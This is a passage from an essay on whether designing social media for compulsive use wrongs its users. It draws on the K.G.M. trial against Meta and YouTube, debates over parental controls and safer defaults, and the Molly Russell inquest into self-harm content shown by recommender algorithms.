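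The evidence therefore gives designers better reason to worry about the compulsive minority than about teenagers in general.

### Whether designing for compulsion wrongs the user

In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that addicting people to social media is wrong both because addiction harms them and because of how companies cause it. Features such as unpredictable rewards and endless feeds work on users whether or not they would approve on reflection. A company that builds these features to sell more advertising treats its users' interest in running their own lives as though it counted for very little, which Bhargava and Velasquez call demeaning.

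They also call it exploitative, and here social media differs from cigarettes because a feed adapts to whatever keeps each user there, while a cigarette is the same for every smoker. The feed uses her own attention to make the product harder for her to put down, and the company earns money from the result. The automatic bar that learned to pour the fourth whisky early would wrong its regular in the same way, even on nights when he got home safely.

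Unlike the thin-skull rule, this account identifies a wrong that does not depend on how badly the victim was hurt. It also applies to the student, an adult whom the complicity account could not cover. But it requires that the companies really do addict people. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that problematic use is real but different from clinical addiction, and the defence noted that nobody had diagnosed K.G.M. with any addiction. Even without a clinical addiction, people have much the same complaint against a company if its design predictably defeats their considered plans and it keeps the design for that reason.

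A stronger objection is that many innocent things are hard to put down. A novelist who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger wants readers to stay up too late, and most of them are grateful. A novel differs from a recommender feed partly because it ends, and partly because the novelist can't see when a particular reader is getting tired and rewrite the next chapter to keep him reading.

The designers' intentions also matter. Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta designs its platforms to deliver value, not to maximise time spent. K.G.M.'s lawyers pointed to YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), from a witness who strongly supports the lawsuits, quotes a Meta employee as writing "We're basically pushers". The employee may have meant this as a bitter joke, and one message does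 not establish what a company of thousands intended. The viewing target is better evidence because managers set it for other people to meet. But it shows only that YouTube wanted more viewing time, which could come from better videos as well as from viewers' weaker self-control.

### Choice, parents and defaults

Google's lawyer Luis Li told the jury that users, not the company, ultimately control how they use their devices. He listed tools that YouTube had offered for years, including parental controls, limits on notifications and a separate app for children. K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, called such tools "band-aids". The tools give an adult like the student some responsibility for her nights, since she could switch autoplay off one afternoon when she is rested. They give a six-year-old much less responsibility, because she can't be expected to look for a setting that would stop something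 she enjoys.

Android Central's *Jury finds Meta, YouTube 'negligent' in trial over addictive social media* argued after the verdict that parents are responsible for what their children watch and use. This has some merit because a parent knows the child, sees her every day and can take the phone away. A law or default that treats every family alike will also annoy families that were managing well.

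But parents can protect children only from dangers they know about. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the risks from an episode of *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the platforms, and that she would otherwise "have never given K.G.M. a phone". Both companies accepted her account of when she learned of the risks for the purposes of their pretrial motions. It is less certain that she would have withheld the phone, since a parent looking back on a daughter's illness will naturally believe that she would have acted, and many parents who have heard the warnings still give their children phones.

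The companies' two defences are also hard to reconcile. If K.G.M.'s mother abused her and her father had gone, as the defence said, then nobody at home was likely to set up parental controls. Children from the most troubled families often have the greatest need for a safe default and the least help in changing an unsafe one. A company that relies on parents to make its product safe can foresee that many of its most vulnerable users will not have that help.

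K.G.M. may have a grievance against her family as well as against Meta. But her parents' failures would excuse the company only if there was nothing it could reasonably have done.

The companies could probably have made their platforms safer earlier. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, argues that the restricted accounts platforms have since introduced for teenagers do not prove liability, but do show that companies can configure their systems more safely. In August 2026, Meta agreed in a settlement with most US states to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. A later change does not prove that the earlier design was negligent, since a company may learn, and courts are wary of punishing people for improving. But the companies did not need to learn anything new to turn autoplay off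 by default, and the main drawback for them would have been fewer views.

Enforcing an age limit is harder. Zuckerberg acknowledged that a meaningful number of people lie about their age to get onto Instagram, and checking ages properly would mean collecting documents or face scans from adults too. That is a reason to choose safer defaults for everyone, which adults can change in a minute, over stricter age checks.

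### Molly Russell

A British inquest four years earlier focused on the kind of material that the Los Angeles jurors had to ignore. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing a lot of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram, Pinterest and other sites. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He concluded that this material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

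"More than minimal" is close to California's "more than trivial", and in both cases the girl's own distress was another cause. But at an inquest in England, a coroner establishes who died and how, and may not decide civil liability. Walker did not have to consider whether Meta or Pinterest had been negligent, and nobody had to pay damages as a result of his finding. His finding was only about causation, while the K.G.M. verdict was also about how the companies ought to have behaved.

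The inquest heard that in her last six months Molly had liked, saved or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material and shown it to her unrequested, sometimes in concentrated bursts. This finding weakens a possible defence, that she had picked out these posts herself. For a girl who was already depressed, a click on such a post was closer to a symptom than to a considered choice, and a recommender that learns from clicks would respond by showing her more.

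That makes her case a clearer example of a recommender amplifying a disposition than K.G.M.'s, where the complaint was mainly about features that made it hard to stop. It also suggests a different remedy, since turning off autoplay would have done little for Molly. She needed software that treated an interest in self-harm differently from an interest in football. Meta could have excluded posts about self-harm from its recommendations to all children. People who wrote about their own illness would have lost some readers, and a few isolated teenagers might have lost the comfort of finding someone who felt as they did. A company could preserve much of that comfort by letting teenagers search for the posts, or by directing them to people trained to help, without recommending the posts to a 14-year-old who had not asked for them.
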